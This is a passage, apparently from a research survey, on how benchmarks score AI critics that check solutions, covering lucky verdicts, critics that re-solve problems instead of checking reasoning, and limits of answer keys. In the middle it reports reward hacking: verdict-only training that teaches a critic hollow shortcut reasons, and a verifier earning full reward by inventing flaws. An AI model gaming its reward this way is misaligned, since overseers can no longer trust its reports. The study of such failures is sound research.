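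Hu and colleagues state that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This figure appears in the paper's abstract but cannot be derived from the published breakdown. Between 19% and 34% of each model's responses made claims that the experts could not verify from the code, such as what an unseen function does. Sonnet 5 also appealed to outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its responses, and the experts found 61% of those claims to be wrong. If no response had both faults, unverifiable and wrong claims together affected about 61% of Sonnet 5's responses, but less than 30% for each of the other three models. These percentages also cover all responses, including those with wrong verdicts.

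The 60% figure is still plausible. Suppose a critic is right on 60% of items and flips a coin whenever it can't work out the answer. It then works out only 20% of the items and guesses on the other 80%, getting half of those right. Two-thirds of its correct verdicts are therefore guesses.

In a separate, automated audit, Hu and colleagues tested six models on about 850 pairs of functions with five kinds of memory and resource bugs. Each model recorded its reasoning in a fixed format, and a largely rule-based program checked that reasoning against the code. Flaws were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with wrong ones. The program found mistakes about how memory state changes in 39% of records in each group. It found a conflict between the reasoning and the conclusion in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones.

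One likely reason is that the models reacted to the general look of the code. In 32% of pairs, the records for the vulnerable and patched functions contained exactly the same errors, although the patch had removed the bug.

This is strong evidence that we can infer little about a critic's reasoning from a right verdict when the critic performs close to chance, but it is weaker evidence about good critics. If nearly all verdicts are guesses, there is no reason to expect better reasoning behind the right ones. For one kind of bug, a failure to release a resource, the models flagged 75% of the faulty functions and 73% of the sound ones, which is close to what guessing would produce. Mistakes by the checking program would also make the reasoning behind right and wrong verdicts look more alike than it is.

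### The right step with the wrong explanation

The guessing model shows how much less room location matching leaves for luck. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, where flawed solutions average 8.6 steps, a random pick is right about 12% of the time. A critic that truly finds 40% of the errors and picks at random otherwise would name the right step in 47% of flawed solutions, and only 15% of those hits would be lucky. With a two-way verdict and coin flips, the corresponding share was 43%. (Real critics can do better than random, because first errors tend to come early in a solution.)

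When Tang and colleagues tested critics on ProcessBench, they also found critiques that identified the wrong step correctly but misexplained the error. One solution miscounted the handshakes at a gathering. The critic named step 2, as the human annotators had, but misunderstood the structure of the problem and "corrected" the total to 22, when the right answer was 12. In a geometry problem about perpendicular medians, the critic again named the annotated step, but it gave conflicting feedback and missed that the solution had misapplied Pythagoras' theorem. In another case, the critic rightly objected to the step that summed a finite geometric series, but it misdiagnosed the mistake and arrived at a wrong final value of 2047/2048. ProcessBench's rule gives all three critiques full credit.

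*ScalePRM* (2025), a paper on training models to check solutions step by step, treats a correct verdict with an incorrect or incomplete explanation as a standard kind of failure. Its prompt for reviewing a checker's work lists this as "wrong reasoning", alongside missed errors and false positives.

Tang and colleagues responded by changing the scoring rule. A critic now had to supply a correction that led to a valid solution, as well as name the marked step. They also loosened the rule by accepting the step immediately before or after the marked one. o1-mini's average across the four ProcessBench subsets fell from 87.9 under the original rule to 65.2 under the new one. Its score on school problems fell only slightly, from 93.2 to 88.0, but it scored just 53.0 and 38.6 on the two hardest subsets.

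The drop cannot all be attributed to bad explanations. Tang and colleagues used their own prompts, and the new rule partly tests problem-solving, since a critic may understand why a step in an olympiad problem fails without being able to finish the problem. The three cases show that the fault exists, but not how common it is.

### Does accuracy track quality anyway?

A reasonable defence of verdict accuracy is that it is objective and easy to measure. Lucky correct verdicts may not matter if critics with higher accuracy also tend to write better critiques. A benchmark that only has to rank critics can still work with many of them, provided luck helps all critics about equally.

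The best evidence for this comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 114 pairs of short descriptions of circuits, written in the language Verilog. Each pair had a buggy version and a correct one, and a model saw only one at a time. The models correctly flagged buggy circuits 1,309 times, and Mahmud audited each explanation. Two language models judged whether the explanation named the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation that the judges had labelled as a false claim.

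In this audit, 94% of the explanations named the real defect, and the most accurate critics were almost always right for the right reason. These results are far better than those for mathematics or software security. The circuits were small (6 to 134 lines), so there were fewer places to go wrong. The 94% may also be a little too high, because humans checked the explanations labelled as false but not those labelled as good.

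People like verdict accuracy because comparing verdicts with labels avoids two problems the audit had in judging explanations. First, the two judges agreed on 93% of explanations, but most explanations were good, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.54. Second, both judges rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 points.

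Still, accuracy could not separate two of the weaker critics. GPT-4.1 scored 69.7% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.2%. Coin-flip guessing would make 43% of GPT-4.1's right verdicts unfounded and 51% of Llama's. In fact GPT-4.1 correctly flagged 112 of the 114 buggy circuits and gave a false technical reason for only eight or nine of them. Llama flagged 84 and correctly explained about 47, so some 44% of its catches had no sound explanation. (Llama's typical response was only 29 tokens long, so many of its explanations may have been vague and not actually false.)

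The two models had similar scores but made different kinds of mistakes. Of GPT-4.1's 69 mistakes, 67 were false alarms. It usually found the bug when there was one and reported one when there wasn't. Llama also raised many false alarms, but it missed 30 bugs as well. A hardware team might reasonably prefer either model, or neither, but the 3.5-point difference in accuracy wouldn't help it choose.

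Verdict matching can also penalize a critic that correctly explains the flaw. Mahmud's standard prompt required the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses a model gave a verdict and then argued against it. Gemma 4 called one circuit correct, then explained that it was buggy because it computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. A reader would learn exactly what was wrong, but the critic scores zero. When Mahmud asked for the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

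A broader comparison partly supports the defence. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to choose the better of two responses and list their main reasons. They then measured what share of the human experts' reasons each model had found. Models that chose more accurately generally also matched more of the human reasons.

Models with nearly the same accuracy could differ widely in their reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini made the right choice about equally often, yet o3-mini's agreement with the human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models preferred the same response as the experts. o3 correctly pointed out that the rejected response exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3-mini based its choice partly on the preferred response's "Under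 100 Characters" label and its use of emoji.

Low agreement with the experts' reasons doesn't prove that a critic reasoned badly, because it may have a good reason that no expert wrote down. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. But incomplete lists can't easily explain why o3-mini did so much worse than o3 on the same items, scored against the same lists.

The defence is weakest when developers train a critic to maximise verdict accuracy. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a model trained to predict experts' scores for flawed proofs can earn full reward while inventing problems. The DeepSeek researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the alleged problems exist.

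Wang and colleagues measured the effect. They trained one version of a critic with a reward for right verdicts only and another with a reward that also depended on matching the human reasons. During training the two versions chose the better response about equally often. But the verdict-only version's agreement with the human reasons fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, while the other's rose to 0.37. The share of the verdict-only critic's reasons that merely praised one response without comparing it with the other went from 18% to 62%. (Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its aims from its trainers. Their results show shortcuts, which need no such intent.)

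Verdict accuracy did reflect the difference on other tests. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the larger of the two trained models scored 75.7% with the verdict-only reward and 82.0% with the combined one. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style, the scores were closer, at 84.9% and 87.1%. So verdicts on unfamiliar, difficult items can still reveal something about the quality of a critic's reasons, even though verdicts on the kind of items the critic trained on revealed almost nothing.

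## Critics that solve the problem again instead of checking the reasoning

The critic that wrote "I get 6" about the pen problem had done the sum itself and compared totals. In this shortcut, called re-solving, the critic works out an answer from the question alone, then calls the given solution correct if the two answers match and incorrect if they don't. If the benchmark asks for an explanation, the critic then writes one to fit the verdict.

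A critic that redoes a single step is still checking the given reasoning, because it works from the solution's own steps. In the pen solution, for example, it could take the 8 dollars and the 2-dollar discount and find that the last line should subtract the discount. A critic that solves the whole problem again doesn't need to see any of the steps.

A re-solver's score depends on how well it solves problems. Suppose it solves a share $p$ of them, and that when its own answer and the given one are both wrong, the two coincide a share $m$ of the time. It approves a sound answer only if it has solved the problem, and it approves a flawed answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sound answers and its accuracy on flawed ones, is then

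$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p + 1 - (1-p)\,m\,\right]$$

If a critic's wrong answers never match the wrong answers in the solutions it judges, a critic that solves 60% of the problems scores 80%, and one that solves 90% scores 95%. The benchmark would rank such critics in the same order as an exam on the same problems. This is a failure of discriminant validity, as with the social intelligence test that mostly measured mental alertness.

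### Signs of re-solving in what critics write

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 4,444 mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. Each model tried every problem 64 times, and the models' average success rate on a problem measured its difficulty. The models then judged one another's solutions without seeing the right answers, and had to write an explanation before giving a verdict.

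As the problems got harder, critics approved fewer of the sound solutions, but their success at rejecting flawed ones showed no clear trend. Critics that re-solve the problem would produce this pattern. A critic that gets a hard problem wrong will reject a sound solution because the answers differ. It will usually reject a flawed solution too, which is the correct verdict, but only because two wrong answers seldom match.

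In one of the problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the colour Alice moved. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the critic, agreed that there were six possible draws and two favourable ones, but then said the answer should be 1/5 and rejected the solution. It could have checked the last step by dividing two by six.

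To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check GPT-4o's explanations for signs that GPT-4o had produced its own solution, and for mistakes in that solution. On hard problems, it found such a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections.

This figure shows that faulty solutions accompany a large minority of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections. It doesn't estimate how often critics re-solve problems, because it excludes every case in which re-solving led to the right verdict. It also counts partial and implicit solutions, as well as any claim about what is actually true, so a critic that corrected only the final subtraction in the pen problem would count as having produced its own solution. And a mistake in the critic's explanation may not have caused the rejection.

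Scores below chance are more telling. On the hardest verbal reasoning problems, some critics had a balanced accuracy under 50%, which is what they would have got by flipping a coin. Some of these problems have only three possible answers. A re-solver that always picks a wrong one never approves a sound solution, and it matches a flawed solution half the time. With $p = 0$ and $m = 0.5$, the formula gives 25%. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation themselves. (Critics that simply find popular wrong answers convincing could also score below chance, without working anything out.)

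Critics don't consistently re-solve problems, however. In another problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the chance that their sum is even. Qwen2.5-72B first judged a muddled, self-contradictory solution whose final answer was that the sum is always even. It noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. It then judged a tidy solution by GPT-4o that left out the case where both people pick 2, and approved the wrong answer of 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B missed this mistake when reading the steps but would have caught it by re-solving the problem.

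### How closely judging follows solving

Bean and colleagues advised testing the suspected confounder on its own. Zhou and colleagues' design does this, because every model both solved and judged the same problems. Averaged over all the problems, the models that solved more also judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear.

The relationship between solving and judging changed with difficulty. On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging improved with solving ability at first, then levelled off at about 65%. In the other subjects it hardly improved. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. One reason may be that a model can know the right answer and still miss a subtle mistake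 in someone else's reasoning.

Even a correlation above 0.9 doesn't show that critics re-solve the problems. Under the formula, every 10 extra points of solving ability should add at least 5 points of balanced accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe a medium-difficulty case in which Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the problems and another model about 50%. Re-solving would put them at least 15 points apart as judges, but the actual gap was about 5. On a harder set, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they judged about equally well. Either the critics were doing something other than re-solving, or they solved problems less well while judging than when asked only for the answer.

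*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the latter. Several models, asked to choose the better of two responses, chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved themselves. Some of this may be noise, since a model that solves a problem once can fail on the next attempt. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 10 to a problem about the graph of a function. When judging responses to the same problem, it praised the one with the answer 4 and criticised the one with the answer 10.

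When Sun and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt, every model judged about 95% of the pairs correctly. This is a problem for tests of this kind because it suggests that differences between models' scores mostly reflect whether the models have the right answer.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, also called S2J, trains the judge to write its own solution before it compares the two responses. The judge earns half a point for a right solution and half a point for choosing the right response. For tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing, a separate scoring model assesses the solution. The share of solved problems that the Qwen model misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, and its average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

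Rewarding the model only for its solutions lowered its judging accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4% on one of these benchmarks, which uses questions with checkable answers. Rewarding only its judgements raised accuracy to 62.5%, and rewarding both raised it to 65.5%. So judging takes some skill beyond solving, even on a test where knowing the answer is most of what a model needs.

The trained model also shows that re-solving and checking can work together. On the graph problem, it first derived the answer, 10, and then correctly identified the step where the other response went wrong. But the reward gives no credit for finding that step, so a model could earn the full point by comparing final answers. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count the result as better critique.

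*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the judge's own answer is wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance for the study, which also included 40 corrected questions on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 model responses as right or wrong. The models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

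The table shows how well three of the five judges agreed with the experts when choosing between a right and a wrong response. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
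| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, all three judges did far worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. When they were given a correct reference, agreement recovered almost completely (last column). This suggests that they could compare answers well enough but mostly lacked a correct one to compare with, though those questions may also be somewhat harder to judge.

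When the judges evaluated a single response, as most critique benchmarks require, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had answered incorrectly. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Across all five judges, agreement without a reference ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on questions they had answered incorrectly.

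Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that people had edited to be wrong. On single responses to questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. With an unrelated reference, taken from a different question, agreement was 0.50. The judges were therefore relying heavily on the answer they were given, although they sometimes identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. The experiment doesn't show how often judges compare answers when they have no reference.

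### Scoring the correction

One way to make a critic do more than give a verdict is to ask it to repair the solution. *RealCritic* does this with 2,093 items from eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The critic writes a critique and a corrected solution, and the score depends on whether the correction reaches the right answer:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(y_{\text{correction}} \text{ is right})\right], \qquad (y_{\text{critique}},\, y_{\text{correction}}) \sim P_{\text{critic}}(x, s, I)$$

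Here $x$ is the question, $s$ the given solution and $I$ the instruction to critique and correct it. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the correction is right and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over the questions.

A good critique is supposed to lead to a better solution, but the critique doesn't appear inside the brackets. The same model writes both the critique and the solution and can see the question, so it can write a poor critique and then solve the problem from scratch. A critic that finds the mistake but can't finish the problem gets no credit, as under Tang and colleagues' stricter rule.

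*RealCritic* acknowledges this shortcut and describes two countermeasures, a tuned prompt and a check on the finished critiques. In the check, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reads each critique and disqualifies it if it solves the problem before criticising the solution, or if it points out errors and then writes a new solution instead of addressing them. Human experts reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% complied with the required format. The researchers concluded that models generally follow the intended procedure and didn't make the check mandatory.

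With 100 critiques, the true rate of compliance could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%, which is still high. But compliance mostly depends on how the text looks. A critic can write a plausible critique before its correction without using the critique to produce the correction, and a reader may not be able to tell. *RealCritic* also reports how many critiques complied, but not how often the checking model and the experts agreed on which ones did.

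Even when a critic's explanation comes before its verdict in the text, it may be a justification after the fact. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studied a model that checks solutions one step at a time. When the model wrongly accepted a step, its explanation tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it wrongly rejected a step, it tended to treat a matter of style as an error. The paper suggests that the model already leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it starts writing about it, and shows that changing the model's internal state can make it stricter.

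*RealCritic*'s own results allow a rough check on re-solving, because the six models also answered the questions directly:

| Model | Solving directly | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the solutions given to critics in *RealCritic* were already right, so a critic that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%. *RealCritic* uses this as its baseline and credits GPT-4o with a gain of 5.1 points. But GPT-4o would have gained 8.6 points by ignoring the given solutions and answering the questions as usual. Three other models would also have gained more this way, although for Llama the difference is tiny.

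This suggests that the critics were not just re-solving the problems, since that would have given them about the same scores as solving directly. The models also rank quite differently in the two columns, which is evidence for the benchmark's discriminant validity. But six models are too few to rely on, and o1-mini's direct score looks too low. It solved only 20.1% of the college mathematics problems directly but 44.1% after reviewing its own answers, so something like an answer-format problem may have lowered its direct score.

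A stronger test would change only the critique. Researchers could remove it or replace it with a false one, and see whether the corrections get worse. If they don't, the critique didn't help. Lan and colleagues came closer to this when they gave Llama2-70B-Chat critiques of different quality and compared its revisions, because the model had to work from critiques it hadn't written.

### When a second solution is good evidence

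Re-solving a problem is ordinarily a legitimate way to check an answer. Accountants, engineers and mathematicians all check results by getting them a second way. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) gives an example in which a model is finding the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33 and answers 27 instead of 3. Someone who sees only the final answer can still redo the calculation and reject the wrong result. Someone who sees the full working can also see that the model gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, and can restart from that step.

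A mismatch between the critic's answer and the given answer is stronger evidence of an error when the critic is better at solving the problems. Suppose half of the given answers are wrong, and the critic and the solver never give the same wrong answer. If the critic solves 90% of the problems, a given answer that differs from its own is wrong 91% of the time. If it solves only 30%, the figure is 59%, not much above the 50% base rate. For a weak critic, agreement is more informative than a mismatch, because two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance when there are many possible answers. Agreement is less informative when the critic and the solver are similar models that make similar mistakes.

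*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, deliberately combines checking the reasoning with solving the problem again. Its reviewers are language models with their own instructions and computing tools. For an important step, a reviewer restates the claim and checks whether the stated grounds support it. It also tries to derive the result by another route or test it on special cases. The separation is meant to keep the reviewer from reproducing the solver's reasoning.

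Krumdick and colleagues' results show that solving a problem again doesn't help when the critic can't solve it. A critic's own answer is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people most need critics.

Comparing answers also fails when a question has several valid ones. If the task is to name a prime between 20 and 30, a critic that answered 23 would be wrong to reject 29. The checking prompt in *OPV* (2025), a system for checking long mathematical solutions, warns against marking a student wrong for giving a different valid answer. The problem is much larger for programs, proofs and essays, where two good answers rarely look alike.

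A critic that solves the problem again will also approve a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, as in the 16/64 example. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents right answers with faulty reasoning in olympiad mathematics and argues that training checkers on final outcomes hides such flaws.

### Telling checking from re-solving

Researchers could separate the two by building items on which they lead to different verdicts.

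The simplest change is to hide the final answer. A critic that reads the steps can still find a mistake in a solution that stops just before its last line, but one that only re-solves the problem has no answer to compare with its own. Another test is to hide the steps and show only the final answer. If this barely lowers a critic's accuracy, its verdicts can't have depended much on the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tried two other prompts, one telling the critic to solve the problem first and one telling it to go step by step. The main trends were the same under both, but the final answers remained visible, so this doesn't show which method the critics used.

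Another option is to use problems that the critic can't solve but whose steps it can check. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether this is generally possible, arguing that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right may also be unable to judge the reasoning, which usually requires verifying several steps. This is plausible when the mistake is a misunderstanding of the whole problem, but a reader may still notice a division by zero in a long proof they could never have written.

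*Hard2Verify* comes close to this test. It uses recent olympiad problems, and 78.5% of its items are open-ended, so they have no short final answer to match. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions and then judged their own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right. This held even for Claude Sonnet 4, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct.

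*Hard2Verify* takes this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving, but the comparison makes that result easy to get. A model that approved every step of its own solutions would score the same on checking as on solving, and to score higher it only has to flag more bad steps than good ones. The experts also marked every step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong, so catching one mistake could count as several correct judgments. Still, the models did catch mistakes in their own failed solutions, where they had no correct answer to rely on.

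Even with the shortcut blocked, the benchmark's ranking of critics roughly followed their ability to solve very hard problems, and the weakest critics accepted almost every step as correct. *Hard2Verify* suggests that critics may need a certain level of solving ability before they can check at all. A correlation between solving and checking ability is therefore weak evidence on its own that critics are re-solving the problems, because a critic that does check the reasoning also needs to understand the mathematics.

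Giving a critic a correct answer with flawed reasoning is the most direct way to test whether it checks the reasoning or just solves the problem again, since a critic that only re-solves the problem will approve the answer and a careful checker won't. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test of this kind. One model answers a question correctly but gives a deliberately wrong explanation, without hinting that anything is wrong. Another model then answers yes or no when asked whether both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Such a test also needs answers with sound explanations, or a critic could get full marks by always saying no.

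*C2-Faith* (2026) plants broken steps at known positions in some mathematical solutions and deletes steps from others. Judges were much worse at locating a broken step than at detecting that there was one, and the best judge at one task was not always the best at another. They also consistently overrated how complete the reasoning was when steps were missing. A critic could make this error by filling the gaps from its own solution or by reading carelessly.

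*RealCritic* contains natural items of the same type. When selecting correct solutions, it favors those from weaker models, because these often reach the right answer through vague or faulty steps. In one example, a very small model is asked how many digits follow the decimal point in 1/2¹⁰ and gets the right answer, 10, from a meaningless rule about multiplying the base by its number of digits. This would be a good test of whether a critic reads the reasoning, but the benchmark checks only the final answer of the correction, so a critic that exposes the false rule scores the same as one that ignores it and works out 10 for itself.

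## How answer keys limit what a benchmark can credit

A benchmark credits only what its answer key records, so a critic can read every step carefully and still lose points. In the 16/64 example, the key contained only a final answer, so the critic that objected to striking out the sixes received no credit. Other keys contain more, such as the number of the first wrong step or a written list of errors. But people have to write those keys, and experts often disagree about what belongs in them.

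### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A final answer is the easiest key to use, since a program can check it against a reference. But a benchmark that relies on it counts every solution with the right answer as sound. Zheng and colleagues could measure how often such solutions contain errors, because they chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for ProcessBench and then had experts check the steps.

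| ProcessBench subset | Right-answer solutions | With a process error | Score of a perfect step-checker under a final-answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 98% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 74% |

The last column shows the accuracy a critic would get under a final-answer key if it agreed with the experts about every solution. On Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, the key would mark a quarter of that critic's correct judgments as wrong. A program that compared only the final answers and ignored the reasoning would score 100%.

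These shares describe solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, and they depend on what counts as an error. ProcessBench's annotators could mark a step wrong for leaving out a necessary justification, as when a model guesses a pattern and happens to be right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower rule, under which an incomplete justification alone doesn't make a plausible claim false. In that study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error.

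The reference answers can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 of the exam's questions and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of loading cycles, and its official answer assumed 10⁷, although 10⁶ is equally standard. Yeadon and colleagues corrected or dropped such questions. A benchmark that used the official answers as its key would have penalized critics that got these questions right.

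A study of geometry problems suggests that a final-answer key can fail almost completely. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a geometry-trained, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model try each problem 16 times. They took 195 problems on which at least one attempt had reached the right answer, and picked one right-answer solution and one wrong-answer solution for each. GPT-5.4, acting as the critic, judged whether the given facts supported the reasoning in each solution. It saw the problem, a written description of the diagram and one solution at a time, but wasn't given the right answer.

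The critic rejected all 195 solutions with wrong answers. Of the 195 with right answers, it rejected 181, accepted 12 and was uncertain about two. The most common faults were relations that the solution had assumed, such as two lines being parallel, and theorems applied without establishing their conditions. If final answers were the key and "uncertain" counted as a miss, the critic would get 207 of 390 items right (53%), about the same as chance.

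Human reviewers checked 20 of the critic's verdicts on right-answer solutions and agreed with all of them. The 20 included all 12 acceptances but only 8 of the 181 rejections, so this is weaker support for the rejections than it sounds. Agreement on all 8 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 68%, though even at that rate, about 120 of the 195 right-answer solutions would rest on faulty reasoning. A second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed, but the two models may apply the same overly strict standard of proof. About 12% of the rejections depended on facts that the written description left open, such as the order of arcs on a circle.

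The critic rejected 376 of the 390 solutions overall, but it does not appear to have done so indiscriminately. All 12 solutions it accepted had right answers, which would be very unlikely by chance. The 181 rejections don't show how often right answers rest on bad reasoning in general, because an automatic solver had failed on most of the problems, the solutions came from a small model, and Yue and Qu selected which ones to audit.

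### Agreeing on the first wrong step

A key of marked steps avoids this problem, but somebody has to find the mistakes. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. The annotators didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but they reported hesitating whenever they were unsure how to, which made their work slower and less reliable. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions but still told them to check every step.

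A reference answer can mislead as well as help. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on seven models by keeping each solution fixed and changing the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. When that answer was false and contradicted a sound solution, the models flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error inside the reasoning. In a related test with eight models, having the true answer helped the models catch more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped them catch faulty reasoning behind right answers. Doctoral mathematicians may resist a false reference better than these models did, but if they don't, a wrong reference could put nonexistent errors into the key.

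Three experts first judged each ProcessBench solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same result. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution on which no three of the five experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions in all.

Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on 47.8%, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. Some of that gap is expected, since agreeing on a flaw means picking the same step out of eight or nine. But the 47.8% leaves out the discarded solutions, so the rate of first-round agreement across all flawed solutions was lower. If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of the flawed solutions too, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of those they labeled before any were discarded. For 26.6% of the flawed solutions that remained, three experts chose the label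 and two did not, and a critic that agrees with either of those two gets no credit.

Some solutions may have no single right step to mark. Tang and colleagues describe a remainder problem whose solution states a false pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4, so either step could reasonably be called the error. In a probability problem, the annotator marked step 2, although the solution had already overcounted the combinations in step 1. In a problem about cherry and cheese danishes, the annotator marked step 4, but Tang and colleagues place the mistake in step 5.

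This is why Tang and colleagues also accepted the step immediately before or after the marked one. But this tolerance makes guessing easier. If the error is equally likely to be at any step, the tolerance raises a random guess's chance of success from about 12% to about 32% on the hardest problems, and from 19% to about 50% on the school problems, where flawed solutions average 5.3 steps. They also required a valid correction, which should stop most lucky guesses from scoring, but a benchmark that adopted only the tolerance would lack that protection.

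Allowing a one-step difference still leaves most disagreements about an error's location unresolved. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently judged 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the error only 43% of the time, and were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

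For the main study, the lead author combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two models, and resolved disagreements without seeing which source had proposed which label. One person's judgement therefore decided 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 for right answers with faulty reasoning, the items that best test whether a critic checks the reasoning.

### What happens to disputed items

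There is good reason to discard disputed items, because if a label depends on which experts happened to be available, scoring critics against it mostly adds noise. But this also removes the solutions that experts can't agree about, which are the ones people most need help with.

Discarding disputed solutions could have a large effect on a critic's score. Suppose a critic correctly judges 85% of the solutions that experts agree on and half of the ones they dispute. If 30% of solutions are disputed, the critic scores 85% on a benchmark that discards them, but its accuracy on all the solutions is 74.5%. The benchmark's users can't calculate the second figure without labels for the disputed solutions, so they can't tell how much the discards affect the score.

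Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include those to the hardest problems, which may have been too hard for their annotators. They also discarded the under 1% of solutions in which the final answer didn't match the reference answer but the experts had found no mistake. Most of these were for olympiad-level problems. Either the reference answer was wrong or several experts had missed an error, and a critic that could determine which would have been unusually useful.

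Annotators can settle some disagreements by explaining their labels to each other. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, annotators who disagreed saw each other's labels and reasons. The benchmark lost only about 15% of its items, half of ProcessBench's rate. The two benchmarks cover different material, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. Some annotators may also have changed their labels without being convinced.

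### Describing the error in words

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides fuller answer keys for five datasets covering mathematics, science, medicine, law, programming and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For most of the flawed solutions, the key includes an expert's account of what is wrong or where the first error is. A critic gives a verdict and names the errors it finds, and a Claude model judges whether the critic and the expert identified the same error.

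This kind of key can show differences between critics that verdicts alone do not. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was much worse at naming the error.

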